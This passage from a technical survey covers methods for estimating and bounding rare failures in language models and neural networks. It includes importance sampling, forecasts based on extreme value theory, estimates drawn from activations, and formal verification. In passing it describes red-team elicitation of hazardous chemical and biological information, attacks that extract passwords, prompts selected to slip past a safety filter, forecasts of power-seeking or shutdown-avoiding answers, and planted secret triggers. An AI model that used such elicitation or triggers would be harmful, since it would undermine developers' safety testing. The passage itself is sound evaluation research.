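Steering requires a direction that produces the behaviour, and tuning it requires some examples of failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) object in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that obtaining those examples can itself be a rare-event problem. This is less of a problem for harmful requests, where the refusal direction can be found by comparing prompts alone, than for behaviours with no obvious sets of prompts to compare.

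They instead train the proposal by changing the model's weights. The event is still defined as yes or no, but a separate graded score, the surrogate, guides the training. If the event is that a certain token appears in the output, the surrogate is the average log-probability of that token over all positions. If the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the surrogate could be the probability of a delete command. A surrogate that also gives harmless outputs high scores wastes samples, but one that misses some of the ways the event can happen can lead to a serious underestimate.

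Yang and colleagues show why raising the frequency of the event is not enough. Let r be the share of the proposal's outputs that contain the event. With N samples, the squared relative error of the estimate is

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how unevenly the proposal has amplified the different ways in which the event can happen. It is zero if training made all of them more likely by the same factor. Each of 300 training steps draws 128 outputs from the current proposal and changes the weights to raise the surrogate, minus a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven and shrinks when they are even enough. The final estimate uses fresh outputs from the finished proposal.

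The tests reach much lower probabilities than the other methods' tests because Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probability they could compute. At every position, a language model assigns a probability to every token, not just the one it draws. Adding up a token's probabilities until it first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears at all, even if the sample never contains it. One output therefore gives an estimate for each of GPT-2 Small's 50,257 tokens. For the model's rarest 50-token events, the reference values have standard errors below 1%.

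For events in those 50-token outputs with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs. Plain sampling needed 92 million. With training included, the trained proposal was about 950 times as efficient as plain sampling. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples fell within a factor of about 15 of the true probability on average.

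Training isn't worth the extra computation for more common events. When the event was three particular words in a set order, with a probability of one in 10,000, the full procedure took more than twice as much computation as plain sampling. Gains were also smaller on Gemma-2, a larger model with 2.6 billion parameters. The closest the tests come to harmful output is profanity, measured by a classifier that adds up word scores and ignores word order. Nobody has yet shown that a surrogate can cover all the forms a harmful answer might take.

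### Extrapolating from an amplified model

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a fine-tuned model still fails by reversing the fine-tuning with the model-difference amplification described earlier. Their family of models, with a setting α, is

log p_α = log p_before + α · (log p_before − log p_after) + a constant,

so α = −1 is the fine-tuned model, α = 0 is the original, and larger values exaggerate the reversal. The logarithm of the failure rate tends to rise along a straight line as α grows, then bends as failure becomes nearly certain. To find a point below the bend, they scan α and measure how far the amplified model's outputs have moved from the original's, which requires no judging of outputs.

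They then judge one batch of 1,024 outputs at the chosen point, α\*, and extend a line back to the setting β of the model they care about:

log P(β) ≈ log P(α\*) + (β − α\*) · s.

The slope s can be estimated from the same batch. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so the slope of its logarithm is the average rate at which a failing output's log-probability changes with α. Token probabilities from the two models are enough to compute this.

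In the password example from the section on searching, α\* is 4.5. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away, so an error of 0.2 in the slope would change the estimate threefold. Even so, 37 of 41 estimates came within a factor of three of direct counts, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. All 41 estimates concern short pieces of code written by one model, Qwen3-8B.

Importance sampling can reweight the same batch instead of using the straight line. Which estimate is better depends on whether the amplified model fails in the same ways as the target. For one programming task, none of the target's failing programs appeared among the amplified failures, and reweighting gave 1.3% of the true rate while the straight line gave 131%. When the amplified failures covered nearly all of the target's, reweighting was usually more accurate, and in one case the straight line's estimate was five times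 too high. Telling which case applies requires the large direct sample that the method is supposed to avoid.

### Models that only return text

All the methods described so far need access to a model's internals or token probabilities, which customers of closed models usually lack. RareTrap, by Eshra and colleagues, needs only prompts and replies. It draws 200 independent numbers from a bell curve and maps them to 40 points in the space that a small open model, the surrogate, uses to represent tokens. Replacing each point with the nearest token gives a prompt, usually a meaningless string. Multilevel splitting then adjusts these numbers to find prompts that produce increasingly extreme replies. With 1,000 prompts per level, and the 10% with the most extreme replies kept each time, a run takes at most a few thousand queries.

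The failures in these tests are very long, highly repetitive replies, which waste computing power. On prompts from one surrogate, the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest replies were entirely hidden reasoning, with no text for the user. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts to Claude, and splitting shifted the sample towards prompts that passed the filter.

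For open models, RareTrap always takes the most likely token, so only the prompt varies. The two closed models ran with their providers' usual random sampling, so their estimates combine rarity from the prompt with rarity from the sampling.

The methods differ in the access they need and in how far researchers have checked them:

| Source | What varies | Access needed | Rarest probability checked | Outputs tested |
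|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Reply | Activations and token probabilities | 1 in 10,000 | Single chat replies |
| Liu and colleagues | Reply | Activations | About 1 in 100,000 | Stories and single chat replies |
| Yang and colleagues | Reply | Weights, for training | About 1 in a billion | 10 to 50 tokens |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Reply | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | A few in 100,000 | Short code |
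| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt | Prompts and replies only | Four comparisons with plain sampling | Up to 100,000 tokens |

No method has been tested on realistic harmful outputs at probabilities as low as those in Yang and colleagues' tests. Estimates of how often a fixed request gets a reply judged harmful have been checked only down to rates of about one in 10,000.

### When the judge errs more often than the model

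Suppose a judge flags a share f of harmless replies and catches a share r of harmful ones. The measured rate is then

r · Q + f · (1 − Q).

If the true rate of harmful replies, Q, is one in 100,000 and the judge's false-alarm rate, f, is one in 10,000, the measured rate will be about 11 times the true rate, even if the judge catches every harmful reply. Taking more samples will not correct this error. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that f is below one in 100,000 requires running the judge on about 300,000 harmless replies without a false alarm.

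This casts some doubt on the 10,000-sample experiment. With a false-alarm rate f of one in 10,000, the judge would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if the model never produced a harmful one. Angell and colleagues list judge error as a limitation but did not measure it, though their results limit how large it can be. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B drew a flagged reply, so if false alarms are equally likely for every request, f is at most about 2 in 100,000 on that model's replies. The same f would produce flagged replies to about 18% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, but the experiment found them for 74%. This argument is weaker if the way Llama phrases its refusals causes more false alarms.

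With importance sampling, false alarms can cause large errors in a small share of runs. In the "Sure" example, a refusal has weight 2, because the target almost always refuses and the unsafe copy refuses only half the time. One refusal wrongly flagged among 500 replies adds 0.004 to the estimate, which is 40 times the true value. If f is one in 10,000, this happens in about one run in 40, and the other runs are unaffected. A tester can therefore catch the worst errors by reading only the flagged replies with the largest weights.

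Missed harm is harder to correct for, because finding it means reading replies that the judge passed. A judge that misses half of all harmful replies halves the estimate, which is tolerable if only the order of magnitude matters. But if the judge never recognises a certain kind of harm, that harm goes unmeasured, as it does when a test run finds no failures. Reichherzer and colleagues use a parser and executable tests instead of a fallible language-model judge, which is possible for code but not for most harmful text.

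### Long outputs

Importance weights degenerate over long outputs, as they do over many inputs, because each token multiplies the weight by another ratio. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average squared weight is about e^(0.01T) for an output of T tokens, or 1.6 for 50 tokens and 22,000 for 1,000 tokens. The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to this average.

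Mixing limits each token's ratio to 1/α, but the weight is the product of these ratios, so the limit is useless over a long output. With α at one half, the weight can reach 32 after 5 tokens and about 10¹⁵ after 50. Switching works better, provided that the opening of the reply determines whether it is harmful. That is plausible for a refusal, which usually comes at the start, but much less plausible for an agent that works for hours and could take a harmful action at any step. Angell and colleagues give formulas that extend their method to reasoning models and long conversations, but these formulas contain the same growing product of ratios and have not been tested by the group.

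Yang and colleagues found that their gains held up as outputs grew from 10 to 50 tokens, but 50 tokens is still only a sentence or two. The weighted ensemble has no ratios to multiply, since the target writes every token, but over a long output many of its final replies may descend from the same few openings. Those replies are less informative than the same number of independent ones. RareTrap can handle very long replies because it applies splitting to the prompt and does not need to weight the reply.

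### Artificial prompts and real use

Users don't send GPT-5.4 strings of 40 nearly random tokens, so the 1.3% is not the rate at which they will see runaway replies. It doesn't bound that rate either, because RareTrap's prompts almost never include anything a user would write. Changing the surrogate can change an estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues agree that their figures are not deployment rates and offer them as a common standard for comparing models.

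There is a little evidence that such comparisons are reliable. In a test of two recent open models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, with two different surrogates, Qwen3.8 was more likely to write too much and Nemotron more likely to repeat itself with both surrogates. But the size of the difference varied, with Nemotron's repetition rate 1.2 times Qwen3.8's under one surrogate and 7 times under the other.

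The StrongREJECT benchmark consists entirely of harmful requests, so its results are not deployment rates either. If one real request in 10,000 were of this kind, and such requests had an average elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the rate in use would be one in 100 million. At a billion queries a day, that would mean about ten harmful replies daily. This average understates the risk from a determined user, who could send a request with a one-in-10,000 elicitation probability 10,000 times and have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

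Properly estimating the deployment rate would require drawing prompts from real traffic, estimating the elicitation probability Q(c) for each, and averaging the results. But a few prompts with high elicitation probabilities can account for most of the average, and a sample of ordinary size may contain none of them.

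## Predicting failures that testing has not produced

Sampling methods estimate a failure probability by counting failures, whether these occur by chance or the tester produces them on purpose. Extrapolation can estimate the probability without observing any failures. The tester measures how close the model comes to failing on a modest number of tests, assumes that these measurements follow a regular pattern, and extends the pattern to inputs rarer than any in the test set. This requires far fewer tests, but the estimate depends on the pattern holding for those rarer inputs, where the tester has no data to check it.

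### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test set to forecast the worst prompt that a model will meet in deployment. They take the elicitation probability Q of each test prompt as a graded measure of how close the model comes to failing, and convert it to an elicitation score,

ψ = −ln(−ln Q),

which rises as Q rises. The inner logarithm spreads out the tiny probabilities. The outer one keeps the forecasts sensible, because every value of ψ corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

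The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the largest draw follows one of three kinds of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of draws above a given level falls along a straight line as the level rises. If ψₙ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

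ln(1/n) = a·ψₙ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and solve for ψₙ at larger values of n. Undoing the logarithms shows that −ln Q is proportional to n^(1/a), so it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

Suppose the top 1% of test prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. Then −ln Q is 13.8 at one prompt in 100 and 9.2 at one in 1,000, so it falls by a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 for each further tenfold step in rarity gives 6.1 at one in 10,000 and 4.1 at one in 100,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 0.002 and 0.017. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would almost certainly show nothing harmful, but the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to produce a harmful reply about once in 60 attempts.

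Forecasts of this kind are sensitive to the few scores used to make them. If the value for the top 0.1% had been 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 0.006 instead of 0.017.

Extreme value theory doesn't guarantee the Gumbel case. Jones and colleagues expect it by analogy with training language models, where the logarithm of the model's error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the computing power rises. Drawing more prompts and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so ln(−ln Q) for the worst prompt might fall in the same way. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but experiments have to show whether it fits.

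### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out hazardous information. Jones and colleagues then computed the probability that the model under test would answer with one particular harmful sentence. This computation takes a single pass through the model. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts as a test set and forecast the results for 10,000 or more.

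For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the elicitation scores, which extrapolates from average prompts instead of extreme ones. The table gives the average size of the error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
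| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. Underestimates give the developer false reassurance, and the forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. However, the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is hard to reconcile with 72% of forecasts being within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

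The chance of at least one harmful reply can be high even when no single prompt is especially dangerous, because small elicitation probabilities add up over many prompts. Jones and colleagues observed this in their data, so a developer who looks only for reliable jailbreaks will miss part of the risk.

A particular sentence is only one of many ways a model can give the same information. As a check, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted the replies containing a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Sampling so many replies takes a lot of computation, which Jones and colleagues suggest reducing with importance sampling. Angell and colleagues used their steered proposal for importance sampling to forecast risk on new prompts, but their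 simulated deployment was only slightly more than twice the size of their test set.

They also tested the method on non-adversarial use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer), such as one casting it as a health assistant. On questions where no test prompt made the misaligned answer the likelier one, the method's forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. The improvement is modest, and answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

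These forecasts all cover deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, because checking a forecast requires running the deployment. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion takes six tenfold steps, at least twice as many as they tested.

The method also assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test set from past use or a small beta test, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and users use models in new ways. They also propose updating the forecast during deployment, which would let a developer see when the scores no longer fall on the line.

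### Why the line can miss

The line can be fitted to any graded score, including the output y of the network in the running example, which fails when y exceeds 8. About 1% of inputs give a y above 4.7, and 0.1% give one above 6.2. A line through these two points rises by 1.5 for each tenfold drop in probability and reaches 8 at about 6 in 100,000, roughly twice the true failure probability. A line through the points for the top 10% (y above 2.8) and the top 1% gives an estimate nearly six times too high. Both estimates are too high because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster than a straight line. The error shrinks as the tester fits the line to points further out in the tail.

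In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse this error mathematically. Part of it is noise from the test set, which tends to make the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of M test scores as the level that one prompt in M + 1 exceeds. On a logarithmic scale, the highest score is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line is too steep. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

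The curvature of the tail also causes error. The forecast is too high when the tail thins out faster than the line, as in the running example, and too low when it thins out more slowly. The most dangerous error arises when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. The line then describes only the common inputs, so the forecast can be far too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. These results may differ from the earlier ones because real users write many different kinds of prompts, while Jones and colleagues had one model write all the prompts for a substance from a single instruction.

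A test distribution that is close to the real one is not enough to predict the worst case in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be as similar as one likes by two standard measures and still have arbitrarily different extremes once the deployment is large enough. Such measures give little weight to the very rare inputs that determine the worst case.

### Training a model to fit the line

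The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far the highest deployment scores lie from it, and adjust the model's weights to reduce that distance.

A model could satisfy this objective by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. In one run without protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a risk score.

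One experiment tested the method on a game in which a small language model must keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, and 0.32% were much stronger attacks optimised by an algorithm against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of the strong attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold, while training that only lowered the risk reduced it less than sixfold. Both kinds of training made leaks far less likely.

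The advantage was less clear in a simulated maze with rare traps, where ordinary training for better performance improved the forecast as much. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal, improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, and cut the overall squared error to about a third.

The main limitation is that training needs a deployment-sized collection of inputs that already includes the rare kind. The strong attacks were usually absent from the 44 test prompts, but they were present in training. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new examples only of kinds covered in training, so the method makes small test sets more informative about known dangers, but there is no evidence that the line is reliable for dangers missing from the training data.

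### Extrapolating from a model's activations

Wu and Hilton looked for regularity inside the model. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as random strings of English words. They drew each token in an input independently. The rare event was the model giving the highest logit to a particular target token.

To obtain reference probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. For each model and distribution, they selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could then use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs, so plain sampling would rarely produce the selected token.

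Their main extrapolation method, quadratic logit decomposition, works with the activations just before the model computes its logits:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations for each.
2. Rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread, and find the smallest change from the average that would make the model output the target token.
3. Split each recorded set of activations into a part a along the direction of that change and a remainder b.
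4. Combine the a from every input with the b from every input, and report the share of combinations that would produce the target token.

The n recorded inputs yield n² combinations, again about 4.3 billion for n = 65,536. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. Suppose the target token appears only when a and b are both unusually high, and each is that high once in 10,000 inputs. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.6 have a high a and 6.6 have a high b, but most likely none has both. About 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations have both, which gives an estimated probability of one in 100 million.

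That estimate is correct only if a and b are independent. The rescaling ensures that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If the same unusual inputs produced both high values, the true probability could be close to one in 10,000, and if the high values never occurred together, it would be zero.

Wu and Hilton tried two importance sampling methods, and both gave better results than quadratic logit decomposition, which beat plain sampling. Both importance sampling methods use gradients to find input tokens that raise the target's logit. One changes the probability of each token separately and did better on the smaller models. The other uses a random walk that can exploit interactions between tokens, and it did better on the larger models. Importance sampling needs no assumption about the activations, but it does have to find inputs that produce the target.

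Wu and Hilton still want alternatives to importance sampling, partly because finding failing inputs can be infeasible, as in their SHA-256 example. They also hope to use the estimates in training, by adjusting a model's weights to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this means finding failing inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Training with an estimate based on activations could lower the probability of failures for which nobody has found an example.

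### How the scoring affects the ranking

To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

r − ln r − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For estimates 100 times too low or too high, the losses are 94 and 3.6. An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, so each method's estimates first went through a fitted formula that replaces zeros with a small positive number. Fitting that formula requires the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester with a real model would not have.

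In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models with a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates. Without the correction, importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. Quadratic logit decomposition didn't have this problem, but it tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

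They also introduced a method that applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the recorded activations, then moves a population of artificial activations towards the region where the model outputs the target token. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its overestimates acted as a safety margin.

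A tester looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, but it does so only because of how these activations depart from independence, and the dependences in a different model might produce underestimates. The new method's fitted distribution also treats the rescaled activations as independent of one another, and the artificial activations the method finds may not correspond to any possible text.

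The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu show that this error is too small to explain the differences between the methods, but it adds noise to the scores for the rarest tokens.

These results are far from practical use. The models have at most four layers, the inputs are random token sequences, and each failure is a single token that an operator could block. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence that needs checking on real inputs, not as a certificate of safety.

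### Computing the estimate from the weights

Quadratic logit decomposition still runs the model on random inputs to see how its activations behave. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, cumulant propagation, that does not run the model at all. The method is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks like the one in the running example but much wider, with random weights and bell-curve inputs. It describes the distribution of the activations at each layer by numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve.

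The calculation starts from the known cumulants of the inputs. At each layer, it computes the effect of the weighted sums exactly and approximates the effect of the non-linear function. It keeps cumulants only up to a chosen order.

The running example shows how this works and why width matters. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2. From this, one can calculate that y has mean 1.13 and standard deviation 1.17 without running the network. If y followed a bell curve with these values, it would exceed 8 about twice in a billion uses, about 16,000 times less often than it actually does. A standard correction using the third cumulant, which measures lopsidedness, raises the estimate to about 8 in 100 million, which is still 400 times too low.

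With only two units, the distribution of y is far from a bell curve. A unit in a wide random network adds up hundreds of small contributions, so its distribution is much closer to a bell curve and a few cumulants describe it well. Wu and colleagues prove that for random networks of fixed depth whose non-linear functions are polynomials, their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy once the network is wide enough.

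The rare-event experiments used cumulants up to the third order on networks with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide. The event was a value in the last hidden layer exceeding a threshold. With the same computation as cumulant propagation, a tester could run about 5,700 samples, which is of little use for probabilities below about one in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller than that, or about 2 in a million, and outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller.

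The method loses its advantage over sampling as networks get deeper. In estimates of average outputs at the same width, it beat sampling about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and 10- to 100-fold with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge that carries similar statistics through 32 layers and uses a learned correction for what they leave out.

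The larger gap is that the good guarantees hold only for random, untrained networks, and training gives the weights structure. Wu and colleagues expect that an algorithm may need a trained network's training history to separate the learned structure from the remaining randomness. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, which rules out real prompts.

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder. The programme is based on a conjecture, which Hilton calls the matching sampling principle, that anything one can estimate by random sampling should be possible to estimate at least as well by analysing the model's structure. The evidence so far comes from networks much simpler than trained models, but if the conjecture holds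 for trained models too, developers could train against rare disasters that never occur in the training data.

### A failure mechanism absent from every test

Now add a third unit to the running network that does nothing unless x₂ exceeds 3.5:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1000 · ReLU(x₂ − 3.5).

Once the new unit switches on, it almost immediately pushes y above 8. The failure probability rises from 3.2 in 100,000 to about 26 in 100,000. In a run of 1,000 tests, there is a 79% chance that no input switches the unit on, and in that case all the scores are the same as before. The line through the top 1% and 0.1% still predicts a failure probability of about 6 in 100,000, roughly a quarter of the true value.

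Recording the activations doesn't help, because the third unit's activation is zero in every test. Recombining the recorded values gives only zeros for that unit, and a distribution fitted to them has no spread in that unit's direction. Both kinds of extrapolation assume that rare inputs are more extreme versions of common ones, but this unit responds to something that common inputs never contain.

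A calculation from the weights does account for the unit, which raises the standard deviation of y from 1.2 to 5.4. A bell curve with the new mean and standard deviation would exceed 8 about 10% of the time. This estimate is about 400 times too high, but it would alert a tester to a danger that 1,000 clean tests did not reveal.

Researchers don't yet have a calculation of this kind for trained language models. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only the common inputs can predict its scores on the rare ones. Someone who plants a secret trigger in a model creates this situation deliberately, as a later section discusses.

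## Proving that no input in a region causes a failure

A successful verification proof covers every input in a region, including those no tester would think to try. It can therefore rule out failures in that region caused by a unit that stays off for every tested input, which running the network on individual inputs cannot do, however well they are chosen.

### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of an input region φ, a network f and an output condition ψ. The goal is to prove that every output the network can produce from the region satisfies the condition, which *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) writes as f(φ) ⊆ ψ. In the running example, the region is the square in which both inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the condition is y ≤ 8. For local robustness, the region contains every slightly changed copy of a given image,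 and the condition is that the correct class keeps the highest logit.

The same problem can be written as a maximisation. If the largest value of y over the square is at most 8, the specification holds there. A verifier only needs to prove an upper bound on y that is at most 8, so it doesn't have to find the exact maximum.

Projected gradient descent can stop short of the maximum. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. After 200 steps and ten random restarts, the network still classified the image as an eight under the worst change that projected gradient descent found. An exhaustive search found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify it as a two.

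A finite computation can cover infinitely many inputs because some functions are easy to maximise over a whole box. To maximise a linear function such as 2x₁ − x₂, we set each input with a positive coefficient to its upper limit and each input with a negative coefficient to its lower limit. No other point in the box gives a larger value, so this one calculation covers them all. A ReLU network is not linear overall, but it is linear across inputs that activate the same units, where a unit is active if the sum it receives is positive. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, so a verifier could in principle check them all.

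A quicker approach is to replace the set of values that each layer can produce with a simpler set that contains it, such as a box, and pass that set through the next layer. If the final set contains no failures, no input in the region causes one.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every specification. A verifier that passes boxes through the network is sound but not complete. A failing value in the final box may be one the network can produce from the input region, or it may lie only in the extra space in the box, so the verifier must return "unknown".

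Conversely, a program can be complete but not sound. Suppose it draws 10,000 inputs from the bell curve and reports a proof if none of them fails. It is complete because it always gives an answer, but it would wrongly report a proof 73% of the time when asked whether the running network's output ever exceeds 8.

Some tools are both sound and complete. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, as sound for all the networks it handles and complete for ReLU networks. A complete tool will always reach an answer given enough time, but the competition sets a time limit for each problem. To discourage guessing, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for running out of time and −150 for a wrong answer.

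### Three attempts on the running example

Write a for x₁ + x₂ and b for x₁ − x₂, so that y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). The simplest attempt computes a lower and an upper limit for each quantity in turn:

- x₁ and x₂ lie between −3 and 3.
- a and b therefore lie between −6 and 6.
- ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) lie between 0 and 6.
- y lies between 0 and 12.

Since 12 is more than 8, this bound does not rule out a failure. The bound is too high because y could be 12 only if a and b were both 6, but a is 6 only at the corner (3, 3), where b is 0.

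The next attempt keeps track of how a and b depend on the inputs. Between −6 and 6, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its two endpoints, which is z/2 + 3. Replacing each ReLU with this line gives

y ≤ (a/2 + 3) + (b/2 + 3) = (a + b)/2 + 6 = x₁ + 6 ≤ 9.

This is better, because x₂ now cancels, but 9 is still too high. At the point (3, 0), for example, a and b are both 3, and the line gives 4.5 for each ReLU instead of 3.

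The last attempt splits the square according to the signs of a and b. In each part, both ReLUs are linear and y is one of the four expressions from the first section:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or zero | Positive or zero | 2x₁ | 6 |
| Positive or zero | Negative | x₁ + x₂ | 6 |
| Negative | Positive or zero | x₁ − x₂ | 6 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

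So y is at most 6 in every case, which proves the specification. The bound is exact, because y equals 6 at (3, 0).

### Interval bounds in deeper networks

The first attempt used interval bound propagation, which works for a layer of any size. Let μ be the list of midpoints of the intervals entering the layer and r the list of their half-widths. If the layer has weights W and constants c, the midpoints and half-widths of its sums are

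μ′ = Wμ + c and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. A ReLU then acts on the two ends of each interval separately. Gowal and colleagues put the cost at about that of running the network twice.

The loss of precision comes from |W|. Without its ReLUs, the network in the running example would compute a + b = 2x₁, which has a half-width of 6 on the square. Interval bounds give 12, because they add the contributions of x₂ to a and b, which should cancel. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies this effect in networks without ReLUs. The exact half-widths in these networks come from multiplying all the weight matrices and then taking the absolute value of each entry. Interval propagation takes absolute values at every layer, so positive and negative contributions can't cancel in later layers.

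These losses multiply with depth. Suppose each of 20 layers replaces two numbers with their sum and difference. The exact range of each number grows 1,024-fold, but the interval bounds grow about a million-fold, so they end up 1,024 times too wide. Mao and colleagues prove that interval bounds for networks with random initial weights typically loosen exponentially with depth, and more slowly with width. Interval bounds are therefore nearly useless for a deep network trained without verification in mind.

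### Carrying linear bounds back to the input

The straight-line attempt generalises to a method called CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. For each ReLU, the method first needs limits l and u on the sum z inside it. If l is at least 0, the ReLU equals z, and if u is at most 0, it equals 0. Otherwise the ReLU is undecided, and two straight lines enclose it:

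αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The method starts at the output and works backwards. To get an upper bound on the output, it replaces each ReLU with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each ReLU with a negative coefficient by its lower line. It then writes the sums inside those ReLUs in terms of the previous layer, collects the terms, and repeats until it reaches the input. The result is one linear function of the input, whose maximum over the region is easy to compute. Terms can cancel each time the method collects them, as x₂ did above.

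The limits l and u come from applying the same procedure to each earlier layer. For m layers of n units, the running time grows in proportion to m²n³, which is more than interval bounds need but far less than checking 2ⁿ cases. The method also handles smooth functions that networks use in place of ReLU, by enclosing their curves between lines.

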